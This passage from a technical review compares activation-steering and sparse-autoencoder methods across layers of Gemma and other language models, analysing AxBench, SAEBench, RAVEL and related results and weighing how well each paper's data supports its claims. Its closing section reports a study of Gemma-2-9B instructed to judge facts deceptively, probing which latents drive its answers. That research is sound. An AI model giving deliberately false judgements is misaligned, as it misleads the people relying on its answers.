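| One vector | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| One vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 |

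A single vector trained with RePS beats one trained with language modelling at all four layers, but the gain is less than half as large at the deeper layer of each model. It falls from 0.093 to 0.038 in the 2B model and from 0.104 to 0.044 in the 9B. The RePS vector also beats ReFT-r1 at every layer, by about 0.1 in the 2B model and more than 0.2 in the 9B, but it beats prompting only at layer 10 of the 2B.

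RePS-trained vectors perform best at only one of the four Gemma 2 layers tested, although Wu, Yu and colleagues write that they perform best overall. In the 9B model, the vector leads LoReFT by 0.135 at layer 20 and trails it by the same amount at layer 31. In the 2B model, it is last of the three RePS-trained methods at both layers. The claim is better supported in the larger Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, where the vector leads by a clear margin, but each of those models was tested at a single layer (22 and 24, respectively).

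The scores of LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS differ by only 0.002 between the two 9B sites. This further suggests that the two concept lists are about equally difficult, and that the vector's drop of 0.268 comes mostly from moving it between layers.

The vector in the first row of the table is trained with much the same objective as SSV, which came last in AxBench at all four sites with scores between 0.001 and 0.072. The vector in the first row scores between 0.568 and 0.788, above ReFT-r1 at every site. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering factor during training and searched 72 settings for each combination of method and objective. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose SSV's settings by how well it detected concepts. SSV's low scores at all four layers were therefore misleading about how well such a vector can steer with better training.

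The paper also contains a test in which the concepts stay fixed while the layer changes. It uses 20 rules that a program can check, such as a requirement to include a telephone number. The user's prompt pushes the model towards the behaviour, and the vector, applied in reverse, has to suppress it. The score is again a harmonic mean of three grades from 0 to 2, but now the absence of the concept counts as success:

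| Objective for the vector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.750 | 0.428 | 0.873 | 0.542 |
| RePS | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.952 | 0.518 |

All the scores are 31% to 46% lower at the deeper layer. The 20 rules are the same at both layers, so a harder concept list can't explain the drop. The order of the objectives also reverses in the 9B model, where RePS leads by 0.079 at layer 20 and trails by 0.024 at layer 31. The second gap is too small to rely on with only 20 rules, but the loss of RePS's advantage is consistent with its smaller gains at the deeper layers in ordinary steering. This supports the earlier reading of AxBench but doesn't prove it, because suppressing a concept is a different task from adding one.

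### SAE latents chosen for what they do to the output

The poor steering scores for SAEs in AxBench come from latents chosen by their descriptions, which mostly reflect the texts that activate them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead choose latents by their effect on the output. They pass each latent's direction straight through the model's final step and list the 20 words or word pieces it promotes most. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and score the latent by how far the most likely of those words rises in the model's prediction. They discard latents whose output score falls below a threshold.

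They tested this on the AxBench concepts for both layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

With the strictest filter, the SAE beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31 but loses to it at layer 20. Arad and colleagues report this difference between the layers and add that the SAE reaches 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scores 0.602. The SAE reaches 86.7% of ReFT-r1's score.

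The win at layer 31 comes more from the rerun than from the filter. The rerun accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330 gain over AxBench's published score, and the filter adds 0.083. At layer 20 the filter contributes more, adding 0.253 to the rerun's 0.102. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also changed the edit by raising the latent inside the SAE and passing on the reconstructed vector, whereas Wu and colleagues add the latent's direction to the original vector.

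Whatever the cause, the SAE's score at layer 31 rose by far more than the 0.018 gap between DiffMean and the SAE there in AxBench. The unfiltered rerun would put the SAE well ahead of DiffMean at layer 31 and slightly behind at layer 20. Arad and colleagues didn't rerun DiffMean or ReFT-r1, so we can't tell whether those methods would have gained as much.

Filtering also changes which concepts are scored, because each AxBench concept comes with one latent, and discarding the latent discards the concept. The SAE's 0.470 is therefore an average over the remaining concepts, while ReFT-r1's 0.401 covers all 500. In a separate sample of latents from every layer of both Gemma models, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, so a threshold of 0.1 could leave a small and unusually easy set. Scoring ReFT-r1 on the same remaining concepts would make the comparison fair.

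SAELogits, a method described on a project website, avoids this problem by selecting new latents for each concept. It ranks latents by how they respond to example texts, then has a language model check whether the words they promote fit the concept. It scores 0.351 at layer 31 of the 9B model, more than double DiffMean's 0.158 but below ReFT-r1 and the RePS vector. Each concept came from the description of a latent, but SAELogits included that latent in its selection for only 31 of the 500 concepts, which is further evidence that the AxBench procedure often picks a poor latent for steering.

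SAELogits has a reported AxBench score only at layer 31, so its lead over DiffMean is untested at other layers. DiffMean also scores lowest at this layer. At layer 20 DiffMean scores 0.322, and SAELogits would need to score higher there than at layer 31 to keep a similar lead.

A separate experiment on six emotions suggests that restricting DiffMean to a single late layer can lower its score considerably. With the best steering strength for each emotion, SAELogits scores 0.702 and DiffMean at layer 31 scores 0.606, on a scale that combines the target emotion with fluency. Applying DiffMean at all layers raises its score to 0.688, closing about 85% of the gap. When the same strength is used for all six emotions, all-layer DiffMean scores higher than SAELogits, 0.672 to 0.624. The ranking therefore depends on whether DiffMean is restricted to the layer that SAELogits uses.

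### SAEs with labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) go further, stating in the title of *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They used layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, at relative depths of 0.40 and 0.76, and replaced the published latent descriptions with their own labels. These came from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They matched a latent to a tag if the latent was active mainly in posts with that tag, dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs.

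Jørgensen and Hansen handled layers more carefully than most studies do, tuning the procedure only on layer 32 and holding out layer 17 to test whether it transferred. They report that the SAE steers better than in AxBench, and that with labels from several forums it comes close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Prompting still does better, so the title overstates the result if prompting counts as a simple baseline, as it does in AxBench.

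The improvement over AxBench's SAE scores appears at both layers. It is harder to judge whether the SAE matches LoRA at both, because the results are plotted without exact values and the LoRA score comes from other concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA, DiffMean or ReFT-r1 on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may also be easier than AxBench's descriptions, since prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade, the only one of the three grades that depends on the label, and easier labels alone wouldn't obviously close that gap.

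The output-score filter made only a modest difference in their experiments, whereas Arad and colleagues found that it gave a large gain at layer 20. The way they match latents to tags may already select latents that affect the output. The procedure also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with that model's public SAEs, so the result may be specific to Gemma. Training DiffMean and ReFT-r1 on the same tags at layers 17 and 32 would show whether the SAE outranks them at either layer.

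## Ranking sparse autoencoders from a single layer

AxBench and MIB treat the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as one method among several, whereas SAEBench compares SAE designs with one another. Testing a second layer in SAEBench takes a lot of compute because a researcher has to train the whole set of SAEs again.

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small. The original ReLU design sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. Gated SAEs modify its structure, and P-annealing SAEs modify its penalty. TopK keeps the largest few latents for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Matryoshka SAEs follow the BatchTopK rule but divide the latents into nested sets. Each set, from the smallest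 to the full width, is trained to reconstruct the vector on its own, which is meant to keep general concepts in the small set and leave specific ones to the larger sets.

The benchmark has eight tests:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's rebuilt vector replaces the original.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it.
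- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept.
- Feature absorption measures how often a general latent, such as one for words beginning with S, stays silent because a more specific latent covers the case.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing certain latents lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions but not on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much zeroing the latents for one of them repairs it.
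- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.
- RAVEL tests attribute isolation by exchanging latents.

### RAVEL with a learned mask

Karvonen and colleagues choose RAVEL's latents with a learned mask instead of the original linear classifier, as Chaudhary and Geiger did in GPT-2 Small.

The mask selects which of Paris's latents take Tokyo's values, and the decoder turns the edited latents back into a vector for the model to use. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples. In half of them the target attribute should change, and in the other half a different attribute should stay the same. The score is computed on another 3,000 examples. The test covers country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates.

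In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the vector so that only the chosen latents change. They omit this error term in RAVEL because adding it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. A RAVEL score therefore depends on both how accurately the SAE reconstructs vectors and how well its latents separate attributes, and a design could rank low for either reason.

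### Matryoshka's lead at layer 12

The main ranking comes from SAEs with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues compare the designs at several levels of L0, the average number of latents active on a token. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs score best on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, and the three main tests of disentanglement, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs score worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

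Matryoshka SAEs are less good at reconstructing vectors, and would rank fifth of seven designs on reconstruction alone when L0 is below 100. In that range, the order on loss recovered, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU.

The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on disentanglement also depends on sparsity and width. They often lose it above an L0 of 200, although RAVEL and TPP scores tend to be highest above an L0 of 400. The designs are harder to tell apart at smaller widths, partly because Matryoshka is the only one whose disentanglement generally improves with width.

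Karvonen and colleagues trained the same designs at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears. They suggest that such a small model represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work well. This is plausible, but the relative depth also changed, from 0.46 in Gemma to 0.67 in Pythia. Repeating the comparison at layer 5 or 6 of Pythia would help separate the two explanations.

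### No comparison of designs across layers

The SAEBench paper compares the designs at only one layer of each model, so it can't show whether Matryoshka would still lead at layer 5 or layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues name other layers as a subject for future work. They also maintain an interactive browser of results for hundreds of SAEs on Neuronpedia, so the data for this comparison may be public even though it isn't in the paper.

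The paper's three-layer results for two Gemma models compare SAEs only by width, because all the public SAEs used for those results have the JumpReLU design. In both models, wider SAEs do better on loss recovered and interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

Scores vary considerably between layers. Unlearning scores are close to zero at layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B, whatever the SAE width, so a benchmark that used only those layers couldn't rank SAEs on unlearning. Sparse probing scores, by contrast, are higher at later layers.

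Layer depth affected how Karvonen and colleagues designed the absorption test. An earlier version measured how much removing a latent hurt performance on a spelling task. This worked only in the early and middle layers, because by the later layers the model has moved the information to another token, so removing the latent has no effect. The new version measures how much each latent contributes to a probe's direction, so it works at every layer. RAVEL still requires an edit at the entity's own token to affect the answer, so it probably has a similar limit.

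Chaudhary and Geiger's earlier study comes closest to testing SAEs at two depths. The Bloom SAE overtook both Apollo SAEs between layers 1 and 5, and no SAE clearly beat the model's own neurons on the country attribute. The comparison isn't clean evidence about SAE designs because the SAEs came from different groups and differed in other ways too.

### Why later papers kept layer 12

Papers from 2026 still report RAVEL scores from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used that layer to audit SAEBench, and *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a new design.

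Researchers have practical reasons to rank SAEs from a single layer. Chanin points out that SAEBench's RAVEL code has entities and prompts only for Gemma-2-2B. Using the same layer also lets researchers compare a new SAE directly with published scores.

Compute time is another reason to use a single layer. Seven designs at six levels of sparsity make 42 SAEs for a single width. RAVEL takes about 45 minutes per SAE on the GPU that Karvonen and colleagues used, or roughly 32 hours for the set. Training takes much longer. Chanin's SAEs needed 8 to 10 hours per billion tokens on an H100 data-centre GPU. At that rate, training 42 SAEs on 500 million tokens each, as in SAEBench, would take about 170 to 210 hours for each additional layer.

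BeFOND, a design by Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder and finds the active latents for each token through repeated updates. With about 524,000 latents, it has a RAVEL Disentangle score of 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. That is a large difference, but the paper's main results give no RAVEL scores for any other layer, so they don't show whether it holds at other layers.

BatchTopK also scored best among the standard designs that Vafaii and colleagues trained at that width, ahead of Matryoshka. In SAEBench, Matryoshka had the best RAVEL scores. Both results come from layer 12, so the ranking depends on how researchers train the SAEs, even at a single layer. The reversal could be due to Vafaii and colleagues using eight times as many latents, training on a tenth of the data, or rescaling the vectors before training.

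### Repeated runs at one layer

Small gaps between designs mean little if the same SAE gets a different score each time it is evaluated. Chanin tested two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12, running each evaluation five times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The SCR and TPP scores use 20 latents, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise.

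| Score | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Cause | 0.655 (0.008) | 0.676 (0.019) |
| RAVEL Iso | 0.736 (0.011) | 0.736 (0.018) |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.696 (0.003) | 0.706 (0.001) |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 (0.004) | 0.722 (0.009) |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.839 (0.004) |
| SCR | 0.363 (0.011) | 0.263 (0.008) |
| TPP | 0.069 (0.021) | 0.045 (0.016) |

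Disentangle, the average of Cause and Iso, varies much less across runs than either score. For the larger SAE, its standard deviation is 0.001, but it would be about 0.013 if Cause and Iso varied independently. Runs with a higher Cause must therefore tend to have a lower Iso, probably because each run learns a mask with a slightly different balance between changing the target and preserving everything else.

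Disentangle is the better score for ranking designs. Chanin calculates that a gap between two single runs is reliable if it is at least 0.004 on Disentangle, compared with 0.075 on Cause.

Retraining an SAE adds more noise to its scores than re-evaluating it does. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures, including RAVEL's Disentangle score, reliably distinguished the variants. On RAVEL's Cause score, a different variant ranked first for each starting point.

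Chanin also tested SCR and TPP on artificial vectors built from known features, where one can check whether an SAE has found them. With 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP had almost no relation to true quality. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Without them, Matryoshka's lead on disentanglement in SAEBench depends mainly on RAVEL, which can't be checked on artificial vectors because it needs a real language model.

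None of these repeated runs tests whether a ranking holds at other layers. Let $s_{m,l}$ be the underlying score of design $m$ at layer $l$, and $\varepsilon_r$ the random error in run $r$. Five runs at layer 12 give

$$s_{m,12} + \varepsilon_1,\quad s_{m,12} + \varepsilon_2,\quad \ldots,\quad s_{m,12} + \varepsilon_5$$

The first term is the same every time, so the standard deviation measures only the random errors. It would be just as small if the design scored far worse at layer 5, or if another design scored best there. Differences between layers can be much larger than this noise. Shafran and colleagues list continent scores for the same model in which the SAE scores 17 points higher at layer 16 than at layer 3.

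Chanin repeated the noise measurements for the other tests on SAEs from layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This extends the results to other models but not to other depths.

### Which tests detect a damaged SAE

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction in the residual stream. Chanin damaged an SAE at layer 12 by shuffling these directions among the latents, so a latent active on text about France, for example, might add the direction for something unrelated. Another version had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

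| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Chanin used fewer datasets or latents for some of these tests, so some scores for the original differ from those in the previous table.

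Sparse probing and automated interpretability don't detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the latents' activations. A larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, which Chanin considers the most reliable test in the suite, also uses only activations. RAVEL and SCR clearly detect the shuffling. The evidence that TPP detects it is weaker, because the TPP score drops by 0.042, only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the original SAE's scores.

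The damaged SAE scores 0.290 on RAVEL, well below the roughly 0.5 that an unmodified model would score. The test feeds the model the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so a shuffled decoder probably spoils most answers even before the test swaps any features.

RAVEL may be less sensitive to SAE reconstruction errors in later layers. Once the model has moved a city's attributes to another token, a poorly reconstructed vector at the city's name should do less harm. Running the same three SAEs at layer 19 would show whether their RAVEL scores still differ.

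### Ninety SAEs in three models

Automated interpretability doesn't use the decoder, while steering adds a decoder direction to the residual stream, so an SAE's interpretability score may not predict how well it steers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAE rankings by interpretability and by steering agree. They trained 30 SAEs on each of three models, using five designs at six levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs were not included. They scored interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and steering with AxBench's procedure.

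They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares SAEs two at a time. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE also steers better. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a tau of 0 means half of the pairs agree.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.46 | 0.218 | 61% |
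| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17 | 0.47 | 0.458 | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.48 | 0.306 | 65% |
| All 90 SAEs | – | – | 0.298 | 65% |

Interpretability is therefore a weak guide to steering in these settings. Two thirds of the pairs behind the pooled figure of about 0.30 compare SAEs from different models, so a researcher choosing an SAE for one model needs the per-model figures.

Agreement is higher at layer 17 (0.458) than at layer 12 (0.218), but the study can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the model because each layer comes from a different model. The two layers are also at almost the same relative depth, so the study barely varies depth. The difference in agreement could also be chance. With 30 SAEs, values between about −0.25 and 0.25 are common even when the two rankings are unrelated.

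Sparsity seems to matter more. Across the three models, tau is 0.543 for SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and −0.219 for those with an L0 of about 520, although the negative value could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most change the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. The percentage gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (tau = −0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering widens for the most effective latents. However, an SAE with a low initial score can gain a large percentage and still steer poorly, so this result doesn't show how the rankings compare after selection.

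To test whether depth affects the agreement, a researcher could train the same 30 SAEs at layers 5 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and calculate tau at each layer, keeping the model, designs and sparsity levels fixed. The researcher would also need to use the same concepts at both layers, because Wang and colleagues draw them from each SAE's own latents.

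## Why a change of depth helps some methods more than others

A change of layer might affect some methods more than others for five plausible reasons, which can act at the same time. Direct interventions support some of these reasons, while others rest mostly on an argument about how the training works.

### Information moves from one token to another

To complete "Paris is in the country of", a model first builds up facts about Paris at the last token of the name. Attention then copies the relevant fact to the token where the model predicts the answer. An edit at the name token can therefore come too early, before the model has added the country there, or too late, after attention has copied it to other tokens.

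This account grew out of research on how models recall facts. In their paper on SAE steering, Arad and colleagues credit several earlier studies with showing that intermediate layers retrieve factual knowledge and add it to the model's vectors. One of these studies is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva and colleagues (2023).

Later results fit this explanation. Edits at the original token lose their effect in later layers, both with DAS in GPT-2 Small and in the first version of SAEBench's absorption test. HyperDAS, which can select which token to edit, often edits punctuation at layer 29.

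These intervention results show that an edit at the original token stops affecting the answer, but they are weaker evidence that copying is the reason. A researcher could test this by blocking attention from later tokens to the city's name, one layer at a time, and comparing the layer where the copying happens with the layer where edits stop working.

Methods that can edit more than one token should benefit as depth increases. Detectors should suffer less than editing methods, because a vector can still contain an attribute such as country after the rest of the model no longer uses that vector.

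Editing too late narrows the gap between methods that all edit the same token. Once the name no longer influences the answer, editing it has no effect, and the Disentangle score approaches 50 for good and bad methods alike. At layer 16 of Llama2-7B, MDAS scores 73 for cities and PCA scores 39. If the same methods edited the name too late, MDAS would lose more than 20 points and PCA would gain about 10. PCA would score higher without isolating attributes any better, because its edits would no longer do damage.

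### The number of layers that follow the edit

With layers numbered from 0, an edit at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B passes through 15 later layers, while an edit at layer 20 passes through only 5. In Gemma-2-9B, 21 layers follow layer 20 and 10 follow layer 31.

Every later layer responds to the edit and adds its response to the residual stream. Let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds, and let $F'_k$ describe how that addition responds to a small change in the layer's input. For a single token, a small edit $\delta$ made at layer $l$ reaches the last layer, $L$, as approximately

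$$\delta_L \approx (I + F'_L)(I + F'_{L-1})\cdots(I + F'_{l+1})\,\delta$$

An edit at the last layer passes through no later layers, so it must act directly on the choice of the next word. An earlier edit passes through many layers, which together can amplify it, shrink it or change its direction. For example, suppose each layer strengthens the edit by 5%. The edit roughly doubles after 15 layers but grows by only 28% after 5. If each layer weakens it by 5%, less than half is left after 15 layers and 77% after 5.

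DiffMean doesn't account for any of these factors, but training a vector through the model's output does. We might therefore expect output-trained methods to have their largest advantage at early layers.

AxBench supports this only in part, because ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean is smaller in points but larger as a ratio at the deeper layer of each model.

The RePS results fit the expectation better, since the gain of RePS over ordinary language modelling shrinks by more than half at the deeper layer of both models. But both objectives train the vector through the output, so the comparison suggests that better training helps more at early layers and provides little evidence about vectors computed from averages.

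Training through the output does not guarantee success either. The supervised steering vector (SSV) was trained this way and came last in AxBench. Wu and colleagues fixed the other learned directions at length 1, but they let SSV's length vary because they found a version of length 1 hard to steer with.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on two models and counts side effects as well as success. Methods with learned interventions tend to balance the two better than methods without optimisation, although none beats prompting under the default scoring. This is evidence that training helps in general, but it doesn't show that the advantage depends on how many layers follow the intervention.

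Some researchers already choose layers with this mechanism in mind. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a difference-in-means steering vector at layer 40, a middle layer, so that half the network remains for the edit to act on. This is a sensible reason for choosing the layer, but it doesn't test the mechanism.

The evidence for this cause is therefore only suggestive. A more direct test would add the DiffMean and ReFT-r1 vectors for the same concept separately at layer 10, then measure how much each edit has changed in size and direction by the last layer. If the later layers shrink only the DiffMean edit, that shrinkage would be a likely reason for DiffMean's lower score.

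### Equal coefficients are unequal pushes

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in all the models it tests, at rates that differ even within one model family. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports uneven growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where activations grow quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and jump near the output.

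Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector of length 20 at two layers. Activations have length 50 at the earlier layer and 200 at the later one, so the vector is 40% of their length at the earlier layer and 10% at the later one. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it turns the activation by about 22 degrees at the earlier layer and 6 degrees at the later one.

The angle matters because it seems to carry most of the information about a concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) covers seven language models and four concept datasets. Probes trained on activations rescaled to a common length did nearly as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes trained on length alone were close to chance. Length still affected the quality of steered text. At high steering strengths, a modest increase in length cut perplexity,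 a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, by up to a factor of 1.8 with little change in the steering effect.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with the growth by making strength relative:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering direction with length 1, and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the activation at that token. At any layer of any model, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 means the added vector is 40% as long as the activation. The paper's experiments try values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and use the same procedure for four methods that add a vector. The other methods rotate the activation or blend it with an altered copy, so they have no setting directly equivalent to $\alpha$.

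A benchmark that used one fixed coefficient everywhere would favour methods whose vectors had a suitable length at the layer tested. This can't explain the reversals in RAVEL or MIB, because interchange interventions take their new values from the same layer, so those values already have the right scale.

#### AxBench's steering-factor curves

AxBench also corrects for much of the growth. Its coefficient is

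$$\alpha = f \times m$$

where $f$ is the steering factor and $m$ is the largest activation of the concept's direction on the detection data. For SAEs, Wu and colleagues take $m$ from Neuronpedia. For a direction of length 1, $m$ generally rises as the model's activations get longer, so a factor of 2 gives a larger push at a layer with larger activations.

The correction differs between methods because $m$ also depends on how closely the activations line up with the method's direction. A factor of 2 may therefore steer more strongly with DiffMean than with ReFT-r1. Choosing the best of 14 factors for each concept reduces this problem. The range of factors is wide, at least in the paper's additional SAE tests, where it runs from 0.4 to 100.

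Wu and colleagues find that as the steering factor increases, the instruction score falls steadily for every method at every layer, meaning that responses become less relevant to the request. The concept score rises and then falls at the earlier layers, but mostly keeps rising at the later ones.

One explanation is that a very strong push at an early layer disrupts so much later processing that the model can no longer write about the concept. A late push acts more directly on the words, so it can keep forcing the concept into the text even after the response stops making sense. The curves could also differ because the tested factors produce smaller pushes, relative to activation length, at the later layers. If so, high enough factors might make the concept score fall there too. Plotting the scores against the push as a share of activation length would help tell these explanations apart.

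The experiment is causal evidence that the best strength depends on the layer, but it doesn't show that strength changes the order of the methods. At all four sites, ReFT-r1 has the highest concept score for any given instruction score, so a different choice of factor would not easily remove its lead over the other steering methods. Given these curves, a benchmark that uses one factor at every layer could make a good method look bad at an early layer, where the factor is past the peak, even if the same factor suits the method at a later layer.

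#### Matching vector lengths across layers

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the steering vectors at different depths the same length, which removed one source of variation. They mainly asked whether a vector that seems to steer towards a meaning might actually steer towards an answer letter.

One study built difference-in-means vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". It then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector built to favour "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected" if it encodes the meaning, but should still favour C if it encodes the letter.

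Three quarters of the way up the models, the letter mattered more than the meaning. Over the five reassignments, the vectors shifted the model's preference between the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, measured as a difference in log-likelihood. The shift between the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. For example, when A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the shift was 3.00 towards the original letter and −0.33 towards the intended meaning.

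Gao and colleagues repeated the test at 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the depth of four models. They rescaled every vector to the length it had at 75%. The tendency to follow the letter still appeared mainly at the later depths, so longer vectors in later layers can't be the cause.

The vectors had equal absolute lengths, so if activations grow over this range, the late vectors were smaller relative to the activations. That would make their stronger effect on the letter more striking. The result also agrees with the whole-vector swaps in MIB, which transfer the answer letter perfectly at the end of the model.

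This would favour DiffMean at late layers in a multiple-choice benchmark whose test questions use the same answer letters as the training questions. The vector could score well by promoting the letter and then fail when the letters change. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about everyday actions, where the vectors reflected the meaning more than the letter. But they steered at middle layers on that dataset, so the difference might come from the depth as much as from the task.

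### Some latents read the input and others drive the output

An SAE latent can become active when a word appears in the text, and it can also make the model write a word. These two roles are easy to confuse. Arad and colleagues' input score measures the first role, as the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on its list of 20 promoted words or word pieces. The output score in their filter measures the second.

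One latent at layer 8 has a list of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With a suitable steering factor, it makes the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

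Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all:

| Relative depth | Typical input score | Typical output score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | High | Near zero |
| Middle layers | Low | Low |
| 0.66 to 1.00 | Near zero | High |

AxBench's two sites in the 9B model fall on either side of this change. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.48, where strong output latents should be scarce, and layer 31 is at 0.74, where they should be common. A latent chosen only by its description is therefore more likely to affect the output at layer 31, which could explain why the output-score filter adds only a third as much to the SAE's steering score there as at layer 20.

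A change in the mix of latents would particularly affect SAEs when researchers choose latents by description or activation. It should matter less in MIB and SAEBench, where a mask selects latents by the effect of exchanging them. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 aren't restricted to the directions in an SAE, so they can combine several of those directions.

#### Is it the latent or the layer?

Output latents are more common in later layers, so steering with them might work better only because of the layer. To check this, Arad and colleagues looked only at later layers, 16 to 25 in the 2B model and 24 to 41 in the 9B. They measured generation success, which counts how many of a latent's listed words appear in the steered text.

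Without filtering latents, generation success averages 0.5 to 0.6 over all layers and about 0.8 over the later ones. Keeping only the later-layer latents with the highest output scores raises it further, to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random gives no such gain.

This evidence is causal, because each test amplifies a latent and observes the resulting text. But it is somewhat circular, since the output score and generation success both depend on the same list of 20 words, and a latent that promotes a listed word has an advantage on both. The gains on AxBench are more independent, because a language model judges whether the concept appears.

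The list may also make early latents look less useful than they are. It shows what a direction would promote if no layers came after it, which describes the direction's effect fairly well near the output but poorly at layer 8. At medium strength, the "primary" latent led the model to write about a teacher responsible for educating the character's son. Arad and colleagues record no steering effect here, although the sentence is obviously related to primary schools. Later layers may have turned the edit into related words that weren't on the list.

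#### The same distinction at one layer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* how much the directions that best reveal a property can differ from those that most affect the model's output, even at a single layer. They studied layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using factual statements that the model was told to judge deceptively. They ranked the SAE's latents both by how closely each latent's direction matched a truth probe's and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that latent.

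The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents. Removing latents that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from broken output.

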